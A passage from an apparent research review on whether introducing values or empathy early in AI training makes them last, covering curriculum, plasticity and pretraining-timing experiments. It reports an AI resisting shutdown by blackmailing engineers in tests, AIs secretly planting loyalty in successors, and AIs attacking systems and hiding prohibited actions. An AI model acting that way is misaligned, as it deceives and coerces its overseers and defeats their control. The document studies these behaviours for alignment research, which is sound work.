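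In one version, the share of choices based on shape rose from 34% to 83%, while accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. The preference for shape appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months and remained as the images became clearer, even though training on clear images normally produces a preference for texture.

Lu and colleagues then presented the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order. The preference for shape was markedly weaker, so the benefit came partly from the order and not only from seeing degraded images. Supporters of staged development need the same kind of comparison for empathy. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports that networks cope better with corrupted images after training on videos that imitate an infant's developing sight.

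Order mattered much less in a similar experiment. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) gradually removed blur from the images over the first fifth of training, then mixed some blurred images back in. They tested the networks on images with corruptions absent from training, such as snow and noise.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
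|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 5.4% | 24.6% |
| Gradual sharpening, with blurred images mixed in later | 6.6% | 17.6% |
| 20% blurred images throughout | 6.2% | 18.0% |
| Blur first, then sharp images only | 20.2% | 23.5% |

Mixing in blurred images at random achieved about 94% of the improvement on corrupted images, with fewer errors on clean ones. Without later reminders of the early stage, the network lost most of its advantage on corrupted images and did far worse on clean ones. The equivalent for a robot would be to keep repeating its first lessons, about dropped toys and cold bottles, after it has moved on to scissors.

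The two findings on early blur are compatible, although Raj and Gandhi see theirs as a challenge to the claim that it is harmful. Early blur led to more errors on clean images in both experiments, but Raj and Gandhi also tested unfamiliar images, where it helped. An early stage can therefore count as harmful or helpful depending on what the experimenter tests.

### Ordered lessons against shuffled ones

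In machine learning, a curriculum usually means showing easy examples before hard ones. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether this helps. They compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders, with many schedules for adding new examples. With ordinary amounts of training, all three orders did about equally well, and none significantly outperformed standard training. Easy-first did help when they cut training to a twentieth of the usual length or less, and when many labels were wrong.

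That suggests a modest role for staging. Starting with easy cases might help a robot that has little time to learn or gets unreliable feedback about how people feel. But the advantage would not last, because robots that started with other cases would catch up given enough training.

Studies of language models since 2025 have given mixed results. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), models trained on text in order of difficulty did better than models trained on the same text in random order. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 percentage points over random order. However, it sorted texts by their measured influence on training, and it suggests the gains may have little to do with how closely the order resembles a child's development. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models go through the same broad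 phases of learning whatever the order of the training data, and that differences in stability between orderings shrink as models get larger.

Order may affect reliability more than the best result a model can reach. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), language models were trained to design neural networks, with examples in either a curriculum or a random order. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of the four steps with reported scores. But results varied more with random order, and at one point all fifteen of a model's designs failed, which never happened with the curriculum. An occasional failure like this would matter more in a robot that looks after children than in a model that designs networks.

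In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at why such studies disagree. They imagine a student with two textbooks. The order of reading makes no difference if the student can reread the books until further reading changes nothing, the books never contradict each other, and the student has room to remember both. Chen and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this ideal in 761 training runs on mathematical skills.

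The average effect of order was about the same size as the random variation between runs. The largest effect was 6.2 percentage points, but two repeats of that comparison gave +1.0 and −1.5. Someone who tries many orders and reports the best one will nearly always find one that seems to help, even when order has no effect. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single successful curriculum, including those in the vision experiments.

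Contradictory lessons were the exception. Chen and colleagues taught models two equally correct but incompatible styles of writing answers. Teaching the styles one after the other instead of mixing them barely changed how many problems the models solved, but it shifted the share of answers in a given style by 27 and 44 percentage points on two sets of problems. When all the lessons used the same style, the shift was about half a percentage point. Their theory predicts that models compromise between the styles when lessons are mixed, but adopt the style taught last when lessons come in separate blocks.

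This weakens the hope that early values will last. Suppose a caregiver teaches a robot to comfort a child before finishing the floor, and its next owner teaches the opposite. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the robot would follow the next owner. However, the effect disappeared when the training text stated which style applied. A robot that learned "in this house, the floor comes first" might therefore keep both lessons and use each where it applies. These results concern how models write answers. Researchers have had to test separately whether the timing of value-laden text matters.

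### Agents that stop learning

In reinforcement learning, bad early experience can do more lasting harm than in image classification, because an agent that acts badly also collects worse data. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) demonstrated an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

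They then checked whether the data or the network caused the failure. They gave a fresh network all the data collected by an agent that had failed after too many updates on its early experience. The fresh network learned quickly, so the data was good enough, but the old network could no longer learn from it. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored experience improved performance across a range of tasks. On one set of simulated control tasks, the typical score rose from 501 to 656.

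This is a lasting mark of early experience, but not one a caregiver would want, because the agent kept a poor way of moving even though better movement would have earned it more reward. If a good habit persisted in the same way, it would look like robustness. Nikishin and colleagues' remedy of resetting the network could then erase that good habit, unless the reward and the stored experience taught it again.

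An agent's plasticity is its ability to keep learning. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp found that simulated agents lose plasticity fastest early in training. Noise in what the agents observed or did could speed up the loss in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found that the loss also depends on how widely an agent varies its actions. If artificial agents have a critical period, its length will therefore not be fixed, and it may end at different times for the same robot depending on whether its home is quiet or chaotic.

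How abruptly the stages change matters too. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained networks on a long series of tasks that used the same images but randomly changed their correct labels. With sudden changes, one network's accuracy on its training images fell from perfect to chance after about 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each task into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect.

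Gradual staging may work against a critical period, although supporters of staged development hope to have both. In Liu and Mou's experiments, gentle transitions kept the networks able to learn new labels for the same images, including labels that contradicted the old ones. A robot trained this way might also remain able to learn bad behavior from its next owner, unless its designers limited what later training could change.

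## When values are introduced in language model training

Language models provide the closest large-scale test of the claim that values learned early are more deeply ingrained, because researchers can choose when in training to introduce those values. The experiments measure whether models refuse harmful requests, how they handle harmful text and how they act in moral dilemmas. None of them measures empathy, since a model could refuse to explain how to poison someone without caring about the victim.

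Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through instruction tuning, which uses example requests with good answers. Developers usually leave values to post-training, but in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues built people's preferences into pretraining. Their models were tiny by current standards, at around 100 million parameters, but they produced less toxic text than models that learned the preferences afterwards. This left open whether the preferences had to be there from the start of pretraining or could be added partway through.

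### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied that question by pretraining models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Their safety material included harmful web pages that a language model had rewritten to keep the useful facts but explain why acting on them was dangerous. It also included conversations, made from the most harmful pages, in which someone makes a dangerous request and gets a refusal with reasons. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm.

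Some models got this material from the start, and others got it only after training on safe text alone for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens. One model saw only safe text throughout. Sam and colleagues compare the delay to how people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

They tested the models after pretraining, again after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and again after training on school maths problems. Further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is as harmless as these maths problems.

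They also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam, a safety-aware method, tracks ten candidate continuations at once and drops the half most likely to produce the harm marker next. The best starting point depended on which method they used.

| When tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
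| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths training | About 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe of all after pretraining, at least with ordinary sampling. Including harmful material with an explanation worked better than leaving it out.

To see how the models represented harm internally, Sam and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in each model's final layer, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts. The earlier the safety material started, the more easily the classifier could separate the two kinds of text, especially if the model had also learned the marker. This probably explains why the earliest start worked best with SafeBeam, which relies on the model's estimate of when the marker is coming.

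Starting early did not make the models less capable. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. Under ordinary sampling, the models with a start at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with harmless requests.

Resistance to deliberate attacks followed a different pattern. With SafeBeam, models that started at 20% or 60% held up better than those that started at 0% or not at all. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

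The earliest start made the models better at telling harmful text from safe text, but often not the best at avoiding harmful answers. Sam and colleagues suggest that safety lessons given too soon may interfere with learning the basics of language and leave the model with shallow rules, while later lessons can build on concepts it already has. This is only a hypothesis, but it would fit the view of supporters of staged development that harder lessons should wait for the abilities they depend on. It would fit less well with the view of any supporters who want values in place from the first day.

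### An earlier start also means more lessons

In Sam and colleagues' experiment, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between models comes from introducing safety material earlier, because an earlier start also meant training with it for longer. Models that started at 0% of training had safety material in the mix for all 600 billion tokens, while those that started at 20% had it for 480 billion and those that started at 60% had it for 240 billion.

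Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety material. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0% got the most safety material but were often not the safest. Their reply is a fair answer to the simplest alternative explanation, that more safety material is always better.

It doesn't rule out that an intermediate amount of safety material is best and might have worked equally well at any point in training. It also doesn't help with the results where starting at 0% did best. For SafeBeam, and for how well the classifier could separate safe from harmful text, the amount of safety material explains that advantage just as well as the timing does.

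### Documents about well-behaved AI

Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. A model trained on this writing may behave the same way once it learns that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material in a final stage called midtraining.

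Tice and colleagues started from 2,671 scenarios in which an AI could gain from doing something wrong. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make it loyal to its own goals rather than its developers'. For each scenario, language models wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters and film plots. In one set of documents, the AI does the right thing and the text explains why it avoided the alternative, while in the other set it does the wrong thing. When the researchers added a set throughout training, it made up about 1% of the text.

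They then gave the models the scenarios as questions with two possible actions. Without any added documents, a model picked the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from its training lowered this to 31%, and adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On another 1,503 questions, for which nobody had written documents, the same documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

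The good documents therefore helped with new dilemmas of the same general kind but had little effect beyond that. Scores on a test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness, hardly changed. The documents also failed to prevent a known problem in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues also tried using fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion, but it helped little with the dilemmas.

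They also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only during a final billion tokens of training after midtraining. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action when told it was an AI, before and after the same post-training.

| Documents added | When | Tokens of added documents | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
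| None | | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaving well | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| AI behaving well | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaving badly | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| AI behaving badly | After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |

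Before post-training, late documents had the larger effect, whether good or bad. But post-training undid more of the effect of the late good documents. Bad choices rose by about 14 percentage points in both models trained on good documents late, and by only 3 in the model trained on them throughout. Supporters of introducing values early would expect this. However, that model was also trained on eleven times as many tokens of good documents, so the effects of timing and amount again can't be separated.

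Tice and colleagues put more weight on the practical implications. A model trained on the good documents only at the very end scored within about 2 points of one trained on them throughout, with less than a tenth of the material. Developers could therefore train a model they already have on such documents. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

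The results for the bad documents are odder. A model trained on documents about misbehaving AI throughout its training ended up choosing the bad action less often than one with no added documents (26.8% against 41.0%). Tice and colleagues think a model with detailed knowledge of bad behaviour may be easier to steer away from it. The harm from bad documents added early did not last, while those added late left the models worse than if they had been given no extra documents. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that what a model learns first has the most lasting effect.

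Post-training may also have been a poor test of how well the good documents' effect would last. Its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing the model, rather than situations where the model itself might deceive or seek power. Post-training that covered the same dilemmas as the documents might have preserved more of their benefit, or made them unnecessary.

### Keeping the amount the same

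Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They pretrained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Three of them had also worked on *From Model Training to Model Raising*.

They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out the values the model being trained should have. A language model then used it to write short first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the training documents. Each reflection comments on what the training document has said so far. Half of the text with reflections was harmful and half was not, so that the model being trained would not learn to reflect on its values only in response to harmful text.

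Minder and colleagues trained one model on these reflections throughout pretraining. They trained another on the same reflections only at the end, by giving it the documents again but updating it only on the reflections. Both models therefore learned from exactly the same tokens and then had the same post-training, so the amount of safety material could no longer explain any difference between them.

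The timing of the reflections made a large difference in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. The model with reflections throughout training preferred the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model given them late in training. The late model did no better than a model with no reflections. The model with reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, whereas the other models favoured learning and creativity. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, its advantage over the late model was only about 4 points.

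Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting attacks. Refusing harmful requests may be a fairly simple skill that a model can learn near the end of training, while weighing values against each other in an unfamiliar situation may take longer.

This might also explain why introducing values late in training worked for Tice and colleagues' dilemmas but not for Minder and colleagues'. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs in situations much like those in the test questions. Minder and colleagues' reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so their models had to generalize further to handle the dilemmas. Late training may be enough for situations similar to those in the training text, while others may require longer exposure. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

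The early reflections gave an advantage in the dilemmas only when post-training used answers in the same reflective voice, so that the assistant took on the character the model had already learned. The advantage did not appear when post-training used ordinary answers to the same requests. The benefit of a good early stage can apparently be lost if the next stage does not build on it.

When the stages did match, the assistant retained some early lessons that post-training did not repeat. Minder and colleagues tested five articles of the constitution in turn, each time removing every post-training example that cited the article. The model with reflections in pretraining still cited the missing articles at 21% of its normal rate on average, while a model without those reflections never cited them.

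Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models followed their values less well afterwards, but those with early reflections still followed them better than the others. Refusals weakened much more. On one set of plainly harmful requests, compliance rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the old safety examples to the chemistry data returned refusals to their previous level and restored most of the models' other values. Raj and Gandhi's image classifiers also needed some of their early training repeated to keep its benefits.

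Two things other than an early start could explain the experiment's result. First, the late reflections came in the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when developers reduce the learning rate. A low learning rate accounted for much of the lasting damage in Pawlak's image classifiers, and it might also keep a model from learning values introduced late. Second, the successful model was trained on reflections throughout pretraining, not just at the beginning. Spreading them across every kind of text might have made their lessons apply more generally. To find out, someone would have to train a model on the same reflections early in pretraining and none afterward.

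### Teaching the reasons

Timing is only one way to make values carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had considerable success with models that had already finished pretraining. They started from the finding that, in fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being switched off.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame gaps in the safety training. It consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools and let it act by itself. They think the model then fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on playing the character of Claude.

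Training the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI resists temptation lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Kutasov and colleagues used answers in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

They got the rate down to about zero with a tenth as much text, using examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These examples looked quite different from the test. But the advice had to be good. The rate was 19% when they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution. The model trained on good advice also did best on a broader automated audit, where direct training on the dilemmas had brought no such improvement.

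In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many just showed a character handling a difficult conversation. Tice and colleagues had found fiction nearly useless. Kutasov and colleagues' stories may have worked better because they described the characters' thinking as well as their good deeds. Tice and colleagues also wonder whether their own models were too small to learn from such loosely related examples.

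The benefits lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but this was a mild test of robustness because that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. For the household robot, it would be like spending another month with the same careful father, rather than with someone who wanted the floor clean no matter what.

There is still a lesson here about how a caregiver teaches, though not about when. If a robot learns as these language models do, the father in the kitchen might do better to explain why he took the scissors away and to discuss what other people should do in their own situations.

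Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gives a more sober view in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem. A model can learn good reasons late in training and apply them in new situations, but developers cannot yet rely on this.

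### Values from the first token

*From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes rewriting the entire training text, which goes further than any of these experiments. Minder and colleagues left the original documents unchanged and added reflections that made up only about half a percent of the training text. Their result is good evidence for introducing values well before the end of pretraining, and it suggests that developers can do so without rewriting everything.

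Sam and colleagues found that models that began with 120 billion tokens of safe text and no safety lessons were often safer, under ordinary sampling, than models that had lessons from the start. This suggests that safety lessons don't need to begin with the first token. The models with delayed lessons were also safer than the model that never saw harmful material, so training only on virtuous text may be a mistake. A model probably needs to learn what bad behaviour looks like, along with explanations of what is wrong with it.

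Minder and colleagues' model might have done just as well if its reflections had started after the first 100 billion tokens, but they did not train a version to test this.

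## Must an agent have felt a need to understand it?

Experiments on the timing of values test when an agent should learn how to act. Staging might also affect how an agent learns to judge how others are doing. An empathy reward can only be as accurate as its estimate of others' welfare. A designer could train a detector on outward signs, such as recordings of crying that people have labelled as distress. Or the designer could give the agent needs of its own, let it learn how its distress arises and shows, and have it use that knowledge to read others.

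Supporters of staged development tend to prefer an agent with needs because they think its concepts are better grounded. Grounding is the link between an internal concept or signal, such as "she is in pain", and the thing in the world it is about. A detector trained on labelled cries may have learned only what crying sounds like, so it could miss a girl who goes quiet because she is badly hurt, and react to a baby crying on television. A robot that has been damaged by heat might treat a hot pan near a girl's hand as a danger before she makes any sound. If this view is right, an agent has to spend time meeting its own needs before it can care for others.

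### Robots that can be hurt

In *Artificial Pain*, Asada proposes first building a pain system into a robot. The robot would then come to perceive pain in others through an artificial version of the mirror neuron system, brain circuitry that responds both to one's own actions and to the same actions in others. Emotional contagion, empathy and sympathy would follow, then a basic morality. Eventually people might owe such robots moral treatment, and would have to decide how the law should deal with them.

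Asada and colleagues have built a small part of this, a soft touch sensor. It is a silicone cylinder containing a disc of rubber and iron particles, with four flat coils to track the disc. Pressing the silicone moves the disc and changes the coils' electrical properties, which the sensor uses to estimate the force in three directions. Rubbing it with a finger produces a gentle curve in the signal, and hitting it with a hammer produces a sharp one. A robot could send the gentle signals down a pathway for touch and the sharp ones down a pathway for pain.

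A robot that can tell a hammer from a finger is still far from minding when the hammer hits it. Asada wants the robot to store each painful experience along with its cause. When it sees someone else in a painful situation, it would recall a similar experience of its own and use it to work out how to help. A robot that had once caught its hand in a drawer would know to open the drawer for someone whose hand was caught. Asada lists the recall and the choice of a helpful action among the problems still to solve, and calls the moral part of the account "the story of fantasy".

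Lim and Yalçin imagine a person asking a robot, "How could you understand how I feel if you've never felt it yourself?" They suggest that a robot that has "lived through experiences" would be more authentic. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but few people would say the low battery makes it feel bad. Lim and Yalçin doubt that programming in a list of bad states and responses would change that.

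They also see a moral problem. If empathy requires the capacity for pain, then building empathetic robots means building robots that can suffer, and it isn't obvious that the benefits would justify this. If a machine could understand suffering without being able to suffer, there would be much less reason to build one that can.

### Finding suffering among unlabelled concepts

Turner argued that genes cannot point to a concept that a brain has yet to learn. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes draws on neuroscience to ask how innate drives respond to such concepts anyway. In his example, an acquaintance named Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. His knowledge of Rita, politics and insinuation sits somewhere in a "huge (probably multi-gigabyte) complicated unlabeled data structure", and a hardwired circuit somehow has to react to the right part of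 it.

Learning does little to explain the connection, because the brain would need a training signal, and something would already have to detect insults to provide it. The designer of a household robot has the same difficulty in teaching it to detect that someone is in pain.

Baby geese show how a brain might solve a simpler version of the problem. They follow whatever mother-like object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like, and that its responses train a more precise detector, which then permanently stops learning. The purpose of a critical period would then be to let the crude detector label examples for the better one. This kind of learning is risky, because goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on boots and boxes, and nothing they see later corrects the mistake.

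Byrnes thinks the brain uses its own experience to work out what other people feel. Being punched in the stomach trains a predictor that controls when the body cringes. The concept "his stomach is getting punched" overlaps with "my stomach is getting punched", so watching someone else get punched activates the same predictor, though more weakly. The innate circuitry can't interpret the concept, but it can detect the cringe signal and use it, together with cues that a person is present, to infer roughly what that person is feeling.

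Millidge thought this same overlap would make agents care by default. Byrnes treats it only as information, which innate circuits can use for sympathy, envy or schadenfreude. He also has to explain why the signal doesn't fade as the brain learns that seeing other people punched doesn't hurt. His newer account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), adds involuntary attention and changes in learning rate, which might help explain this, but the account is still a sketch.

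### Learning to read one's own expression

Yoshida and Man built a working version of this idea. This time the Possessor saw its partner's "expression" instead of the partner's true energy level. The expression was five numbers that a small network computed from that level. The network's weights were random and never changed, so the numbers had no obvious meaning. The Possessor's own expression came from an identical network.

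The Possessor knows its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to work backwards from one to the other. It does this with another small network, the self-decoder, which it trains to minimise

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ (dec_θ(vₙ) − sₙ)²

Here vₙ is the Possessor's expression at moment n, sₙ is its true energy at that moment, N is the number of moments in the batch, and θ denotes the decoder's weights. The loss is the average squared error of the decoder's estimates of the Possessor's own energy. Computing it requires no human labels and no information about the partner.

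The Possessor then feeds the partner's expression into the same decoder, which gives an estimate s̃ of the partner's energy. In the grid world, where an agent's drive is the square of its energy, the coupled Possessor's drive becomes

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × s̃²

Yoshida and Man varied what the Possessor could observe about its partner, whether the partner's estimated drive counted toward its own drive, and whether the decoder learned or kept its random starting weights. They ran each version 20 times. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the grid world, with 95% confidence intervals.

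| What the Possessor observes | Decoder | Partner's drive doesn't count | Partner's drive counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's raw expression | Trained | 356 ± 29 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Partner's raw expression | Untrained | 368 ± 31 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Partner's decoded energy | Trained | 342 ± 36 | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Partner's decoded energy | Untrained | 295 ± 26 | 1,182 ± 791 |
| Nothing | Trained | Not tested | 2,147 ± 558 |
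| Nothing | Untrained | Not tested | 1,628 ± 795 |

The agents in the third column did about as badly as if nobody had fed the partner, so a trained decoder was useless to a Possessor that gained nothing from feeding its partner. When the partner's drive counted toward the Possessor's reward and the Possessor could observe the partner, training the decoder more than doubled survival. The benefit is less certain when the Possessor could not observe the partner, because those two intervals overlap widely. Raw expressions worked about as well as decoded energy, probably because an agent that gains from feeding its partner can learn which expressions mean the partner needs food.

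Yoshida and Man did not expect the untrained decoder to help, but it kept partners alive much longer than no coupling did. They saw no such effect in the simpler food-sharing world, and suggest that the grid world's continuous energy levels may be responsible. One possible explanation is luck. An untrained decoder gives wrong numbers, but they still change in a regular way as the partner gets hungrier, and in some runs they may happen to change in a useful direction.

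Suppose a meal raises the partner's energy from −0.5 to −0.4. With an accurate decoder, the estimated drive falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the Possessor receives a reward of 4.5 at the experimenters' settings. An untrained decoder might estimate the same two energy levels as 0.2 and 0.3. The estimated drive then rises from 0.04 to 0.09, and the Possessor receives a reward of −2.5 for feeding a hungry partner. If the decoder happened to estimate them as 0.3 and 0.2, the reward would be 2.5. Differences like this could explain why the results with untrained decoders varied so much.

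The order of training therefore matters, because until the agent can read its own state, its empathy reward is close to noise and may even teach it to let its partner starve. A false reading also stopped Sanyal's controller from helping. If early training can have lasting effects, an agent first trained on a meaningless reward might also pick up habits that are hard to unlearn.

The agent reads its partner with the same network it trained on itself, which is a better argument for staging than a general preference for easy lessons first. But reusing the network doesn't require developing the agent in stages. Yoshida and Man successfully trained the decoder and the behaviour at the same time, on the same stream of experience. They did not test whether finishing the decoder first would have worked better. A designer could also train the decoder in advance and install it in the agent at the start.

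### When others express themselves differently

The experiment depends on both agents having the same expression network. If f turns the Possessor's state into an expression, the decoder learns to reverse f. If the partner uses a different function g, the decoder's estimate is

s̃ = f⁻¹(g(s))

which is guaranteed to equal the partner's true state s only if g is the same as f. Suppose, for simplicity, that expressions are proportional to need, and that a visiting grandfather shows half as much discomfort as the robot would. The robot will read half of his need. Because the drive is a square, its reward will register only a quarter of his true drive.

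A robot's signs of need can look nothing like a person's. It might show a low battery with a blinking red light, and learning to read that light would teach it nothing about a human face. Lim and Okuno's robot overcame this problem because its caregivers responded to its needs with baby talk, which it learned to connect with its own states. It therefore depended on people's responses as well as on having needs of its own.

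People born unable to feel pain come closest to a natural test of whether understanding requires experience. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of people with this condition while they watched others get hurt. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that two regions that respond to others' pain in most people, the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, also responded in these patients. According to The Psychologist, patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, a pattern not found in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues suggest that the patients, who cannot simulate others' pain, imagine it instead.

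The substitute may be imperfect, since *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes such people's responses to others' pain as blunted. Some evidence also suggests that dulling people's own pain dulls their response to pain in others. In experiments by Claus Lamm, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'*, people who took a fake painkiller reported less pain from a shock and saw less pain in somebody else receiving one. But in a preregistered study reported in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, 45 people with a fake painkilling gel on their right hand showed no less empathy for pictures of injured right hands than for pictures of injured left hands. If one's own pain does affect empathy, the effect may be general rather than tied to a particular injury.

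The patients had never felt pain, so they show that people can respond to a kind of suffering they have not had. But they had presumably been hungry, frightened and sad, so we can't tell from them whether an agent with no needs at all could do the same.

### Trapped in a vat

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) use an agent's own experience in a way that doesn't involve reading expressions. Their task is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. An agent crosses a small grid, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and losing 0.01 for each step. Some squares contain vats, and some vats contain a person. The agent can smash any vat next to it, but if it walks into one, it is stuck until the episode ends.

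The agent also keeps a set of imaginary goals, each of which assigns random rewards between 0 and 1. From its own movements, it learns how much it could earn under each goal from any position. Being stuck in a vat is bad for almost all of them. To judge how an action affects somebody else, the agent puts the other person's position into its own value estimates:

R_emp = (1/N) Σ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)]

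Here Qᵢ is the estimate for imaginary goal i, N is the number of goals, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Smashing the vat improves the trapped person's prospects under most goals, so the agent earns a reward. Because the goals are random, the agent doesn't have to assume that the other person wants what it wants. Bussmann and colleagues' empathic agent does assume this, because it judges the other's position by its own task.

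In two layouts where a rescue required a detour, agents with only the task reward saved the person in 0% and 3.5% of episodes, while agents with the complete reward did so in 99.8% and 99.7%. Agents using Bussmann and colleagues' method saved people close to their route but did poorly when they had to make a detour. The complete reward also penalizes the agent for reducing its own future options. Without that penalty, agents in one layout with nobody to save smashed nearly every vat to take a shortcut.

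This is a good demonstration of what an agent can do with its own experience, but it doesn't show that the agent needed that experience. In their comparisons, Tong and colleagues removed parts of the agent's reward but never removed its chance to get trapped. They also gave the agent a complete view of the grid, including everyone's position.

The method assumes that the same situations are good or bad for both agents, rather than that both express themselves alike. This assumption works for vats, but a waterproof robot could lie at the bottom of a bath for an hour unharmed and learn nothing from it about why this is dangerous for a toddler.

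### Emotion concepts without a body

Language models have no body to maintain or injure, yet they can answer many questions about emotion correctly. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) evaluated six models available at the start of 2025 on five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests. The questions include how a man most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace (relieved) and how best to handle a colleague who has just lost his job and started crying.

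Some of these questions were available online, so the models may have seen them in training. But when ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of the tests, people found them about as difficult as the originals, which suggests that the models were doing more than recalling memorised answers. A harder objection to answer is that every question describes the situation in words, while a robot in a kitchen has to work out for itself what has happened.

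In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories to find a direction in its internal space for each emotion. The directions differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, much as people's ratings of emotions do.

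In one test, a user writes that they feel great because they took some Tylenol and their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, increased activity along the "terrified" direction in the model's later layers. The user sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so a detector of happy words would have missed the difference between apparent and actual welfare. The model detected it even though it has never had a body that an overdose could harm.

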